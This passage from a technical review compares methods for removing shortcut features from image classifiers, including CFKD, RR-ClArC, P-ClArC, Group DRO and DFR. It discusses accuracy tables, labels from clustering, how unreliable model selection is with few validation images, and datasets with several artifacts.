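| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
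| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| **Mean** | **64.7%** | **84.1%** | **78.9%** | **75.2%** | **71.3%** | **68.8%** |

CFKD was best in six settings and RR-ClArC in two. CFKD's lead was especially clear on the blond-hair task, where the confounder is gender and the other methods achieved little. Gender shows in many features, such as hairstyle, beard and make-up, so a single direction in the activations may capture it poorly.

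In Delzer and Bender's comparison, only Group DRO and P-ClArC improved the network in every setting. P-ClArC did much better there than in the comparisons by Pahde and colleagues, but Delzer and Bender also retrained the later layers after adding the projection, so their results probably overstate how well P-ClArC works without retraining.

The asymmetric version of Camelyon17 reversed the usual ranking. Reweighting came first, closely followed by P-ClArC and Group DRO, while RR-ClArC and CFKD brought no improvement on average. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's altered tissue images, found them plausible and could not tell what had gone wrong. This is a weakness of CFKD in specialised fields, because only a pathologist could say whether an altered image shows cancer.

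The ranking is less clear for the worst group. The table gives the mean worst-group accuracy over all nine settings, along with four of the individual results.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
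| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| **Mean of all nine** | **22.3%** | **63.4%** | **60.5%** | **47.9%** | **48.4%** | **35.8%** |

CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC shrinks to three points. Each beat the other in four settings, and they tied on the follicles. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst group accuracy, while Group DRO raised it by more than 33 points. Delzer and Bender chose the final networks without looking at worst group accuracy, so a different choice might have produced higher figures. Even so, the best method's mean of 63% is far below what a hospital would want.

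### Results with labels from clustering

Artifact labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy. The clustering produced usable labels in five of the nine settings. Each cell shows average group accuracy with the true labels, then with SpRAy's labels.

| Setting | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
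| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6 → 86.8% | 78.6 → 76.1% | 61.3 → 64.2% | 52.1 → 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4 → 90.4% | 85.2 → 76.2% | 77.1 → 76.8% | 73.9 → 68.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7 → 57.0% | 65.9 → 64.6% | 56.3 → 59.6% | 57.5 → 54.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.1 → 75.8% | 81.5 → 76.5% | 81.0 → 77.0% | 81.8 → 77.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8 → 68.8% | 76.6 → 78.3% | 79.2 → 73.5% | 82.7 → 76.1% |
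| **Mean of the five** | **63.7%** | **79.1 → 75.8%** | **77.6 → 74.3%** | **71.0 → 70.2%** | **69.6 → 65.7%** |

The average loss is only one to four points, even though some of the labels were poor. In the smiling task, most of the "bold watermark" labels on unsmiling faces were wrong, yet P-ClArC lost little more than a point.

However, these averages leave out the four settings in which SpRAy failed, where someone relying on clustering would have had no labels and so no correction. If those four networks count as uncorrected, RR-ClArC's mean over all nine settings is 71.4%, compared with 78.9% with true labels and 64.7% with no correction. P-ClArC's mean is 70.6%. Relying on SpRAy therefore loses roughly half of the improvement these two methods can achieve, mostly because it finds no usable groups in four settings.

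RR-ClArC's result on the follicles is the most worrying in the table. With SpRAy's labels, the corrected network was almost four points less accurate than the original. P-ClArC used the same labels and did slightly better than with the true ones, so poor labels alone can't explain both results.

### Choosing a network with two validation images

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this inconsistency to how they chose the final networks. They tried many combinations of settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. Most minority groups had two validation images, so a single image could change that average by 12.5 points.

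With so few images, a bad network can easily be selected by luck. A network that gets only 10% of a minority group right has a 1% chance of being right about both validation images. If someone tries 200 such networks and their results are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets both right. Networks that differ only in their settings make many of the same mistakes, so the real risk is lower, but it still grows with the number tried. A good network that gets 80% of the group right has a 36% chance of getting at least one of the two images wrong.

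The settings that worked best on the validation images were not always the best on the test images. On the asymmetric blond-hair task, P-ClArC worked best at layer 1 on the validation images but at layer 6 on the test images. On the follicles, choosing settings on the validation images led to a CAV from a support vector machine and a test result of 76.6%, while a pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

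Wrong artifact labels make it even harder to choose a network. In the symmetric smiling task, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones. But another network among the 20 with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the one chosen with true labels. Evidently the noisy labels had still produced a usable CAV, and the drop came from mislabelled images in the validation set. For the follicles, RR-ClArC's validation scores with SpRAy's labels had no useful relationship to the test scores.

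Correct labels therefore matter most in the validation set, so an analyst who has time to check only a few dozen by hand should probably start there.

Reweighting had no settings to search and Group DRO had mainly one, so with these simpler methods there were fewer chances to pick a setting that looked good by luck but didn't work. This may be why Group DRO's results were so steady.

### How much the ranking can be trusted

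Some of the differences between the methods are no larger than the noise. For the symmetric squares, SpRAy's labels differed from the true ones for only three of 1,000 images, but RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. For the asymmetric squares, seven labels differed and P-ClArC scored nine points lower with SpRAy's. Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 per setting, so they have no direct measure of how much results vary between runs. The gap of less than four points between the means of RR-ClArC and P-ClArC is therefore weak evidence that either method is better. CFKD's improvement of 19 points over no correction is much too large to be noise.

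CFKD also had an advantage over the other methods. Its teacher was a second network rather than a person, and Delzer and Bender had trained it on a version of the dataset with equally large groups. The task was difficult because the methods' own training data lacked this balance. The teacher labelled the new images and provided the feedback accuracy used to choose the final network. For the other methods, this choice had to rely on a handful of minority images.

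The argument for this design is that the teacher stands in for a human expert, who would also be able to tell a smile from a watermark. This is reasonable for faces but less convincing for tissue images, and few experts would have time to judge 4,000 altered pictures per dataset. A fairer comparison would give every method the same balanced validation set, or give CFKD a human teacher with a realistic limit on the number of images.

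Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD. However, Delzer and Bender report CFKD's failure on Camelyon17, and they mostly used its default settings while searching extensively for good settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC likewise came first when its own developers, Dreyer and colleagues, ran the comparison. Neither method has yet won a comparison run by a team with no stake in the result.

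Reweighting had the opposite problem. Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out images, because holding images out would have left the other methods with less training data or given reweighting more. Instead, it used 32 of the original training images, 8 from each group, which the network already classified perfectly in most settings. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.999, the loss is only 0.001, so retraining hardly changes the last layer. The exception was the follicle dataset, which provided 93 images per group. The network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and reweighting came second out of the five methods. Group DRO had a similar handicap, since it normally trains a network from scratch but here had to repair one that had already memorised the minority images.

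Reweighting and Group DRO do far better with plenty of data. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 88.3% for reweighting and 88.9% for Group DRO on the standard benchmark version of the blond-hair task, where the minority group has many more images. In Delzer and Bender's two small versions of the task, both methods scored between 36% and 43%. Their comparison is therefore a good guide for someone with a thousand images and a very strong shortcut, but it doesn't show that CFKD or RR-ClArC is better in general.

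### Several artifacts at once

Each dataset in this comparison had one intended confounder, but real datasets often have several. This is a serious problem for methods that depend on groups, because every additional yes-or-no artifact doubles the number of groups. With two classes, one artifact makes four groups and three artifacts make sixteen. If each of the three artifacts independently follows its usual correlation in 98% of images, the chance that all three break it in the same image is 0.02³, or eight in a million, so a dataset of 1,000 images will almost certainly contain no such image.

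Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that CFKD avoids this problem. Its explainer produces several counterfactuals for each image, each meant to change a different feature, so one round can expose several shortcuts. This is plausible, but it depends on the explainer finding every feature the network uses.

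Correcting one shortcut can also make another worse. *MiMu* (2025), which studies transformers with several shortcuts, reports an example from a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Product-of-Experts, an existing correction, raised accuracy by 6.4% on a test set aimed at one shortcut but lowered it by 2.4% on another test set. The three rounds of *Reveal to Revise* had no such setback, perhaps because the earlier penalties stayed in place. The risk is a reason to repeat the tests for every known artifact after each correction, as well as search for new ones.
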